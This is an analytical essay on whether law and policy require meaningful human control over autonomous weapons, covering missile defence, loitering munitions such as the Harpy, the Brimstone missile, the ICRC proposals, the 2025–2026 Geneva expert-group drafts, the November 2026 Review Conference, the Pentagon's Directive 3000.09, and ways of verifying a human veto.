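Missile defence is the easiest case, since an incoming shell has nobody inside it and a delay could kill the people it is aimed at. But the veto protects less than the table suggests. The AIV and CAVV, which advise the Dutch government on foreign policy and international law, considered Patriot and the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun system similar to Phalanx, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). They conceded that operators may be too slow to prevent a wrong shot, although they can shut the system down afterwards.

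The "if" part of the rule therefore provides most of the protection against a first wrong shot. The weapon fires only at missiles, and little else in the area resembles one. The loss of the British Tornado showed that such a rule is only as good as the weapon's ability to recognise missiles. States could make this exception safer by adding conditions about where the weapon operates, such as a reliable feed of data on friendly and civilian flights.

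Under these rules, the Super aEgis II could not use its fully autonomous mode, even though Amoroso and Tamburrini regard the Korean demilitarised zone as a fully structured environment with no civilians. A human still has to check whether a target is wounded or surrendering. According to the ICRC, a programmer can't reduce this check to a list of gestures, because a soldier laying down his rifle may look the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it, and states disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a request to negotiate. Someone crossing the zone may also be a defector, which a soldier at the screen might guess from seeing the person's own side shoot at him.

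The Harpy differs from missile defence on every count. It attacks, it finds its own targets, and the radar it strikes may have a crew and may have been moved next to a school. Its users could comply with the default only by adding a camera and a data link, so that a person could look at the radar and choose to strike it. If they already knew where the radar was and had planned the attack, an exception might allow approval, in which the operator only confirms that nothing relevant has changed.

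Amoroso and Tamburrini think a veto would not be enough for the Harpy. They fear that attacking weapons will become so fast that supervision gives only an illusion of control. They also argue that automation bias is worse when a person can only override a decision the machine has already made.

Swarms add another problem, because one operator can check only a few drones at a time. But he does not always need to check each one. Suppose he identifies a line of enemy tanks and launches a salvo of missiles that coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute the choice of targets to the operator, even though each missile appears to choose its own, because he ordered the destruction of that specific line of tanks. A swarm that spreads out over a district to look for tanks is different, because the operator has not seen what it will attack.

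Searching swarms may also behave in ways that nobody programmed. The ICRC says that commanders could predict the performance of a complex swarm only as a range of probabilities. It doubts that they could then direct the swarm or limit its effects as the law requires.

### Whether planning can be enough

Limits set before launch are at least as old as homing weapons. AIV and CAVV describe a German torpedo from the Second World War that steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. It travelled 400 metres before it switched on its microphones, presumably so that it would not home in on the submarine that had fired it.

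The Dutch defence of such limits depends on the meaning of "loop" in "human in the loop". AIV and CAVV distinguished a narrow loop, in which the weapon selects and attacks a particular target, from a wider loop, in which people set objectives, choose a weapon, consider the effects on civilians and plan the attack. A Harpy leaves humans out of the narrow loop but not the wider one, because people decide what kind of target it may attack, where and for how long. In the advisers' view, the weapon only carries out rules that humans wrote and makes no decisions itself. The real decision to use force has moved from the moment of attack to the launch.

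This requires the commander to know before launch how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors and whether its settings leave room for attacks on the wrong objects. If she knows this and the limits are tight, the view is plausible, since an artillery officer also makes her last decision before the shell lands.

The Dutch government told parliament that humans keep a crucial role in the wider loop even though they can no longer stop the attack. Members of the green party GroenLinks objected that it was wrong to settle for this, according to a parliamentary record.

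The advisers later became stricter. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) concluded that fully autonomous weapons lack meaningful human control if nobody can intervene, and that armies cannot use them lawfully. The advisers also wanted human control at the various stages of decision-making. But their conclusion concerned weapons that use machine learning to interpret rules, so it arguably does not cover a Harpy, which compares signals with a stored library. They still thought the Netherlands needed partially autonomous weapons for its security, as the Dutch government (2022) noted in its response.

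Himmelreich's test, whether an outcome depends reliably on a commander's order, gives the wider loop some philosophical support. Amoroso and Tamburrini explain that the outcome may be a probability. Suppose the people on a road face a 1 per cent risk of a mistaken strike if a weapon is launched and no risk if it isn't. The commander controls whether they face that risk, even though she can't control whether the strike happens.

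That is a good reason to hold her responsible if she launched knowing the risk. It does not make her a fail-safe actor, since her control ends at launch and the people on the road may be hit an hour later. She also has to know that the risk is 1 per cent on this road today. The figure may come from trials on an empty range, while this road is full of refugees and other machines.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a way to make the planning more careful. Her model is the advance care directive, in which a patient records what treatment she wants in case she later becomes unable to decide. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" that authorises a weapon to take certain actions in certain future situations.

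Devitt's proposal is for operations that move too fast for people to follow, move so slowly that people stop paying attention, or involve too many machines acting at once. Careful moral reasoning can't be sped up much, so she wants commanders to do it beforehand. They would work with the weapon during development, exercises and simulations. Trainers could slow a simulated missile exchange enough for commanders to think through each decision, or compress a month-long underwater patrol into an afternoon. The resulting directive would state what the weapon may do and who is accountable for it, and investigators could later compare the directive with what happened.

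Such directives would probably improve on a hurried launch order, but the medical analogy has two weaknesses. A patient decides about her own body, whereas a commander accepts risks on behalf of civilians who have not been asked. Also, doctors or relatives must still judge whether the patient is in the situation she had in mind, and a weapon beyond human reach would have to make that judgement itself. Commanders could instruct it to stop in any situation the directive doesn't cover, but it might not recognise one. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough for this purpose.

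The wider loop, Himmelreich's account and advance directives all face the objection that the scene may change after launch. Under the ICRC's test, commanders who activate an autonomous weapon must assess every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes. For example, a commander should not launch a weapon if they can foresee that the enemy will park radars beside hospitals and the weapon would strike there anyway.

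### The Brimstone missile and the size of the box

A commander is more likely to pass this test if the area is small and the search is short. Amoroso and Tamburrini call such limits "boxed autonomy" and generally consider them insufficient, except where the space and time are so restricted that the choice of target can be reliably traced to a human.

The British anti-armour missile Brimstone is a good test of this exception when it is used to search a marked-out area. It cannot loiter, so firing it into an area without targets wastes the missile, which gives the operator a reason to make sure beforehand that targets are there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it a borderline case but decide against allowing it, because the missile still chooses which vehicle to hit.

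They find support in the missile's history. An earlier version could only attack autonomously, which the rules of engagement for the war in Afghanistan did not allow. The Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a human could select the target with a laser. The manufacturer called this a "man-in-the-loop capability".

This shows that a major user found the autonomous mode unacceptable in Afghanistan, where insurgents often drove the same kinds of vehicle as civilians. The mode may still be acceptable elsewhere. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law, and the modified missile kept the option of searching a defined area. Using that option against a column of tanks in an empty desert would raise fewer doubts.

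The size of the area in which a missile may select its target matters less than what is in it. Suppose an operator has just watched six enemy tanks drive into a fenced yard, and nothing else is there. She is willing to destroy any of them, so it makes no moral difference which one the missile hits. If a farmer is also in the yard on his tractor, the missile's target selection determines whether he lives, even if the yard is only 50 metres wide.

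Her choice is decisive if two conditions hold at launch:

- She has identified everything in the box that the weapon might strike, and would accept a strike on any of it.
- Nothing that would change her mind can arrive before the weapon stops searching.

By this standard, Amoroso and Tamburrini are too strict about Brimstone. The yard with six tanks hardly differs from the line of tanks in their own salvo example, which they treat as human selection. They are right to be strict about an operator who draws a box around a wood because she suspects it contains tanks.

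How likely the second condition is to hold depends on both area and time. Suppose that the box is clear at launch and that unexpected civilians then turn up at random, once every 50 hours on average in each square kilometre. The chance that at least one group arrives during the search is

P = 1 − e^(−0.02 × area × hours)

where the area is in square kilometres.

| Area searched | Search of 6 minutes | Search of 9 hours |
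|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 0.2% | 16% |
| 100 km² | 18% | almost 100% |

The arrival rate is invented, but in general the expected number of arrivals is proportional to the area searched multiplied by the search time, so a commander who halves both cuts expected arrivals to a quarter. If a weapon searches one square kilometre for six minutes, she can reasonably rely on what she saw before launch. Something will almost certainly have changed if a Harpy NG searches a large area for nine hours, and she can't know what or where.

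People's arrivals are less regular than the formula assumes. Markets open in the morning, schools close in the afternoon, and refugees arrive in groups. A six-minute search that begins as school ends may be more dangerous than an hour-long search at night. Not every arrival leads to harm, because the weapon may find no target nearby. The table therefore can't be used to set a legal limit in minutes, but it shows why limiting only time or only area would leave a large gap.

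### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC would set two prohibitions and restrict all other autonomous weapons. It wants to ban weapons designed or used to target people directly, and weapons whose functioning and effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposes the following limits:

- They may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.
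- Users must limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes.
- Users may activate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a human must be able to supervise them and intervene in time. Where this is not feasible, they need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them.

The restriction to objects that are military by nature is meant to ensure that a target is still lawful when the weapon reaches it. A warship remains a military objective, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon and look the same. The restriction would also have barred software from choosing targets at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if the station supplied fuel to the army.

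Such limits have precedents. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small bombs. It exempts some that carry fewer than ten, provided each bomb is designed to detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. States also banned mines that people set off, but anti-vehicle mines remained legal under restrictions.

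Both proposals vary control with the type of weapon, but they differ on weapons that no specific rule covers. The ICRC's proposal would allow, within the limits, an autonomous weapon that falls outside the two prohibitions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it until states had agreed on an exception. They worry that a state might otherwise develop a dangerous weapon that the prohibitions don't cover.

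Because a radar is military by nature, the ICRC's limits might permit a Harpy to spend ten minutes searching for radars over an empty stretch of desert if it then destroyed itself. But the default rule would require a human to select the radar.

The ICRC's ban concerns weapons that people trigger or whose target profile represents people. It does not cover a weapon that targets tanks, even though such a weapon kills their crews. Amoroso and Tamburrini put crewed vehicles in the same class as people and would require at least approval, even in a desert or on the high seas. Requiring approval better protects a crew that is trying to surrender, because a human might notice the tank's turned turret and open hatches.

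The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC gives weapons that incorporate machine learning as an example of those likely to be unpredictable. A broad reading could cover any autonomous weapon that recognises targets with a trained image classifier. But the ICRC also says users need to predict a weapon's effects only with "a reasonable degree of certainty", which a well-tested classifier might allow in simple surroundings. The ban applies most clearly to a weapon that keeps learning after activation.

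The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offered wording for the ban on anti-personnel weapons and the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, both missing from the Geneva draft. The ICRC argued that police forces might otherwise adopt anti-personnel weapons developed for war, and that criminals or terrorists might get hold of them. Anews reports that the ICRC repeated its call for both prohibitions after the treaty conference in November 2026.

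### Speed and mass attacks

The strongest military argument against requiring approval is that it takes too long when many weapons attack at once. Suppose 40 rockets reach a base within 20 seconds and an operator needs 5 seconds to approve each interception. He can approve only four, so the base would need ten operators. He could approve all 40 with one button, but that would amount to switching the system on.

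Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander may also get "dirty hands" by refusing to use AI that could reasonably be expected to reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces. If she relies on a slower or less discriminating human process because it is more familiar, people may die who could have lived.

These arguments are convincing for missile defence, and both proposals accommodate them. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow a veto for weapons that defend only against objects, and the ICRC requires supervision only as far as it is feasible. An army could use the same exception against a swarm of uncrewed attack drones, however many there are. Incoming crewed aircraft are a harder case because they may be friendly or civilian, and shooting one down by mistake kills people.

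The case for speed is weaker when an army is attacking. A defender has to respond when the rockets arrive, but an attacker usually chooses when to start and can allow time for a human to check the target. Filler's argument is also weaker here, because requiring approval need not make a weapon less precise. If a drone distinguishes a tank from a bus better than a soldier does, the army can keep the drone and have an operator confirm its choice. The army then loses some time, along with any correct attacks that the operator mistakenly stops.

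A mobile rocket launcher may drive away before anyone approves the strike. If only one side waits for human approval, the other may win engagements by shooting first. Devitt cites the military writer Mick Ryan, who expects planning, decisions and action in war to keep getting faster, and she points out that human thought will not speed up.

Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this is itself a reason for an international rule. If all sides have to wait for people, attacks can go no faster than people can think, apart from some defensive uses. Operators who are still in contact with their weapons can also stop an exchange that two automated systems have started by mistake. The reply depends on both sides keeping the rule, and an army that expects its enemy to cheat will want a faster mode in reserve.

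An army can recover some of the lost speed by letting people approve groups of targets instead of single ones. If an armoured column with 30 tanks crosses a border, an officer can look at the column once and order a salvo against all the tanks, which takes hardly longer than approving an attack on one. She still decides what the weapons attack, provided that she has seen the whole column and it contains no ambulance.

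## Whether human control is a minimum requirement in law

By December 2026 there was still no treaty on autonomous weapons. An army that launches a weapon nobody can call back therefore breaks international law only if it breaks the general rules of war. Whether it does is hard to say, partly because people who say that the law requires human control may mean different things:

- Existing law already requires human control over attacks, however well a machine might do without it.
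- Existing law requires results, such as sparing civilians, and armies can't achieve them in practice without human control.
- Existing law is not enough, and states should adopt a new rule that requires human control.

### What governments and campaigners claim

The ICRC comes closest to the view that existing law directly requires human control, because it holds that people themselves must judge whether an attack is lawful. But it expects a fail-safe actor only where feasible.

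Russia and the United States treat human control as a means of complying with humanitarian law. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the Russian delegate at the preparatory meeting in September 2026 called human control an important element in ensuring compliance. The American delegate spoke of "the necessity for control and human judgment" in upholding it. If control matters only for its results, the need for an operator depends on how well a weapon performs without one. An army could remove the operator and still comply if the weapon one day spared more civilians that way.

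The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Austria and many others want a new treaty. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots have called for states to negotiate a binding protocol within a year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Russia and the United States say existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

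When campaigners for a new rule claim that existing law already requires human control, opponents can ask why the new rule is needed. Campaigners can answer that states often write down a rule to end arguments about whether it exists. The ICRC avoids most of this difficulty by asking for more than it finds in existing law. In its August 2026 working paper, it asked for additions to the Geneva draft so that the text would "not merely restate" humanitarian law.

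The number of states that support a treaty is weak evidence of what existing law requires. In October 2026, 163 states voted at the United Nations for a resolution calling for negotiations, which shows that they want a rule but not that they believe one already exists. Unwritten international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law obliges them to, and several states with a strong interest in these weapons deny any such obligation. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye, for example, said in September that references to control and human judgement set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control.

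The claim about results is the easiest to defend at present, because hardly anyone thinks current weapons can apply the rules on distinction and proportionality unaided in a crowded city. But it supports requiring a human fail-safe actor only where that person would change the results. Over an empty stretch of sea, a military could get the same results by restricting the weapon before launch.

### The December 2025 draft

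The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva spent three years looking for wording that all these governments could accept. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, proposed a draft in 2024 and kept revising it, so delegates called it the rolling text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, sets out "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group had agreed on the wording only provisionally.

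Under the draft's central provision, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed to ensure" that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. This wording suits Russia and the United States because it describes control as a means of compliance, but someone who thinks the law requires control for its own sake can accept it too. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, explains that the chair had moved the idea from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes the draft weaker evidence that existing law requires human control.

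The draft then lists five measures through which states "should" ensure this control.

States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations. This gives investigators someone to question afterwards, so it mainly serves as an accountability attractor. A commander could do everything it requires before launch, without supervising the weapon afterwards.

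The people responsible should also be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The draft's examples of control are all limits that people can set before launch, rather than ways to steer the weapon in flight: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It sets no maximum for any of them, so a duration of nine hours would count as a limit. A separate provision prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). That would probably rule out a nine-hour search over a city, though perhaps not over a desert.

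A third measure would prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. For example, a weapon could not learn on its own to classify delivery vans as military vehicles and start attacking them. However, a weapon that never changes its parameters satisfies the measure even if nobody supervises it, and it can still misidentify a single van as a troop carrier.

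The measure on deactivation comes closest to requiring a fail-safe actor. Under it, states should ensure that the weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them automatically. Because of the "or", a state could meet the measure with a timer and no abort command. Even a state that chose the abort command would not have to assign anyone to watch for mistakes. The draft also does not define "timely", so it is unclear whether the weapon must be stoppable before it hits a wrong target or only before it hits another.

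States should confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. These limits leave an operator with fewer errors to catch, but they don't require an operator.

A commander could comply with all five measures while using a weapon that nobody can stop. Suppose she studies an area of empty desert, concludes that an attack there would be lawful and launches a weapon that searches for radars. It can search only 20 square kilometres, for at most half an hour, and strike only one radar. Its library of radar signals is fixed, and it destroys itself when the time runs out. If a family stops beside the radar ten minutes into the search, she cannot stop the weapon to protect them.

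Other parts of the draft would make an operator more effective where there is one. States should provide interfaces that people can understand, train operators in what the weapon does badly, and try to reduce automation bias. They should also test the weapons in realistic simulations.

The draft sets stricter requirements for accountability than for control. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable for the use of these weapons and "must" have internal procedures for investigating incidents, but only "should" ensure that someone can switch a weapon off. This is partly because accountability for war crimes is settled law, whereas a general duty to fit an abort switch would be new.

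### From the July draft to the September report

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. According to the ICRC's working paper, the draft included a requirement that was not in the December version, that the weapons' operation be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Traceability would let investigators reconstruct a weapon's decisions, and the other three qualities would make its mistakes rarer or easier for an operator to recognise.

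The July draft also omitted the restriction to military targets, which the ICRC wanted restored in a stricter form. The ICRC still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiating a treaty and urged states not to weaken it.

The text was weakened during the group's last week, which ended on 4 September. The transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records disputes over wording even where most delegations agreed on the substance. On 3 September the chair removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already had. He kept another paragraph although some delegations objected that its terms had no agreed meaning in humanitarian law. These terms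 were presumably predictability and related ones, since the paragraph had the same number as the one the ICRC described.

The next evening the chair proposed stopping the clock so that delegates could continue past their deadline. They adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch describes it as significantly watered down and blames Russia and the United States, among others. The table compares the December draft with the September report. Its information on the September report comes from Human Rights Watch and from what the French delegate said the following week.

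| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Needed for compliance with the law | Still needed for compliance |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Absent, then added by July | Removed |
| Ethical considerations | States should give them due regard | Removed |
| Law that the weapons must comply with | International law, especially humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
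| Design and development | Covered along with use | References removed |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | Only with human intervention | No limit agreed, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should ensure it | Not agreed, according to France |

Removing the limit on self-modification probably weakens the operator's role as fail-safe more than any other cut, because the limit was the only measure in the December draft that explicitly called for human intervention in something a weapon might do during its mission. Predictability and explainability would have helped an operator do the job, but a weapon without an operator could have had both. Human Rights Watch does not list timely deactivation among the cuts, but even if that measure survived unchanged, a timer would satisfy it without an operator.

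RBC-Ukraine reports a bigger change, saying that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed a requirement that a human check targets selected by AI before a strike. That requirement would in effect have made a human approve every attack, but the December draft contained nothing so strict, and the ICRC did not mention it when listing the most important parts of the July draft. RBC-Ukraine may be referring to the broader provision on a human assessing the legal obligations, which a commander could satisfy before launch.

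The word order may also have changed. The December draft has "human judgement and control", while the American and Turkish delegates spoke in September of "control and human judgment". If the report uses their order, "human" strictly applies only to judgement, and a government could argue that software may exercise the control. The French delegate, however, took the report to reaffirm that humans exercise control over these weapons. Italy's delegate added that they may do so directly or indirectly, which probably covers limits set before launch.

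Governments also disagreed about how much they had achieved. The American delegate praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking". Panama regretted that the report lacked guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still wanted to use the result as a basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch agreed that the result was a sufficient basis.

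### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, before the convention's Review Conference, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. They included a majority of the convention's members (70 of 128). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

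Russia used that power on the first day, 16 November, by objecting to the participation of observers such as the European Union and civil society groups. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that this kept the conference from adopting an agenda. According to the same article, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia.

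The delegates reached agreement early on Saturday 21 November. Some would not accept a mandate to "negotiate", so they settled on "develop", as the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The word is "elaborate" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Either verb lets the work continue without committing anyone to a treaty. According to Anews, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to produce an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

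Military powers now also disagree among themselves. RBC-Ukraine, citing *The Guardian*, reports that China and Iran were willing to support a new protocol, although both had abstained in October. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement. France had sounded more open in September, when its delegate said the new mandate could be for negotiations. A government that prefers voluntary rules may therefore still accept human control.

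The United States told the conference that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at a summit that month, but it would not accept a binding treaty. These positions are compatible, because a government can think human control is necessary and still want to decide for itself what control means in each case. But if it does, other governments cannot hold it to any particular standard.

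Even if the group recommends a treaty in 2028, it may not require a fail-safe actor. The new mandate concerns the application of humanitarian law, and a government that thinks this law requires only certain results can argue that good sensors and a timer are enough. Supporters of human control would have to get an explicit requirement into the text, and judging by the September session, that will be difficult.

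They could also negotiate outside the convention. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots has named the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, as another forum. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against the call for negotiations, so they would probably stay out. A treaty without them could still make it harder for member states to buy such weapons or to fight alongside armies that use them, but it would not protect people from the weapons most likely to be in use.

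### The American directive

The United States already has its own rule on autonomous weapons, the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Because the directive is a policy rather than a statute, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

The directive does not define the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise. Human Rights Watch challenged the United States to define the phrase when it promoted it to other governments in February 2023, according to iTnews' *Nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*. This vagueness has some advantages, because different weapons need different supervision. But it also allows an official to decide that a commander's judgement before launch is enough, so that nobody has to be able to stop the weapon.

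Other parts of the directive are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon will stay within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended, and will otherwise break off the engagement or request more input. That safeguard works only if the weapon detects that it can't stay within those constraints. Operators must also have an interface they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

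The directive's category of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons closely resembles weapons with a fail-safe actor. Operators can intervene and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon has failed. The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to belong to this category, but it makes some supervised weapons easier to approve. For example, a gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles under an operator's supervision does not need a special review by senior officials, while a weapon that searches for targets unsupervised does.

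That review takes place before formal development and again before the armed forces receive the weapon. Each time, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. They check, among other things, whether the design allows for appropriate human judgement and whether the weapon will stop or seek input when it cannot carry out an attack as intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

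A human veto is therefore one way to get easier approval, not a minimum requirement. This seems sensible, since it gives designers who want to avoid delay a reason to include an abort function. The incentive is weakest in wartime, when officials are most likely to find an urgent need and operators are most likely to face jamming.

### National weapons reviews

Most states are party to Additional Protocol I, and Article 36 requires them to determine, before using a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy. Türkiye stated in September that it understood the report's paragraph on legal reviews to apply to each state only according to its own obligations.

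A review could make a fail-safe actor compulsory for a particular weapon. Suppose government lawyers examine a drone that recognises tanks well in open country but confuses them with lorries in towns. They could allow it to attack autonomously in the desert but require an operator to approve any attack in or near a town. This would be more precise than a single international rule for all weapons, because the reviewers know the weapon's test results.

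A weapon does not have to be lawful everywhere to pass legal review. If a drone can be used lawfully in a desert, reviewers have no reason to ban it altogether, and its safety then depends on whether commanders follow the conditions on its use. Reviewers have to test the operator as well as the drone. Otherwise, they may approve the drone for use in towns by relying on an operator who will be supervising ten drones at once.

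Software updates make it hard to decide when to review a weapon. A missile may stay much the same for 20 years, but an army might update a drone's recognition software every week, and each update could introduce a new mistake. Under the December draft, states should review any change that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets or what effects it will have. The American delegate said the group had run out of time to agree on when and how to review modifications. Reviewing every small update would be impractical, but reviewing only those the developer considers significant would let the people who want to ship the software decide what gets reviewed.

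Each state conducts its own reviews, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish them. A government has good reason to keep them secret, since a list of conditions in which its drone fails would help an enemy. But other governments then have to take its word that a review happened and was strict. The December draft encouraged states to exchange review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. After the September session, the United States and India also proposed exchanges of practice. These might spread good methods, but a state that reviews its weapons badly could decline to take part.

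### Checking from outside whether a veto exists

Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Inspectors could count missiles or measure their length, but the difference between a drone that needs approval and one that attacks by itself may be a setting in its software. An army could show inspectors the drone with approval switched on and change the setting after they left.

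The chair told delegates that, on his reading of the September report, whether a weapon fits the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what it is capable of, regardless of its purpose or primary function. This would make inspection easier, because inspectors would only have to establish that a drone can select and attack targets by itself, not which mode its crew used on a given day. But the description may also cover many drones whose crews never use the autonomous mode.

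Wreckage can sometimes prove that there was no veto. The two unexploded drones from Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so nobody could have called them back. An antenna on a captured drone would not have proved that there was a working veto, because the operator might have been asleep, the enemy might have jammed the link, or the software might have failed to carry out the abort command.

To find out whether operators use their veto, investigators would need records from both the weapon and the operator's console, showing when the weapon selected each target, what the operator saw, how long they had to decide and what they did. Designers could make it hard to alter these records unnoticed. For example, the console could immediately send an outside body a cryptographic hash of each record, which is a short code computed from its contents. The body could not read the record from the hash, but could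 later use the hash to check whether the record had been changed. An army could still refuse to hand over the records, and if a drone is destroyed, only the console's records may survive.

Even honest records can be hard to interpret. If an operator vetoed none of 500 attacks, the weapon may have made no mistakes, or he may never have checked its targets. Investigators could learn more by comparing his decisions with what the weapon hit, or by examining how he responded to errors planted in exercises. Both would require an army to reveal much more than it normally does about its targets and failures.

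Physical limits are easier to check than human supervision. An expert can estimate how long a missile can fly from its engine and fuel, and the missile cannot search for longer than that, whatever its software does. States that distrust one another might therefore find it easier to agree on maximum search times for weapons that operators cannot stop after launch than on a duty to supervise them.

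Compliance would be hard to verify, which is a reason to expect cheating but not a decisive objection to a rule. The convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system either, and many of the rules of war depend mainly on armies training their own soldiers and punishing their own offenders. A legal requirement would give weapons designers a reason to include an abort command and military lawyers a reason to object if it were missing. It would work less well where a human veto makes an army lose battles, because a commander who is losing drones to jamming has a much stronger motive to disable the veto than anyone has to blind enemy soldiers with a laser.
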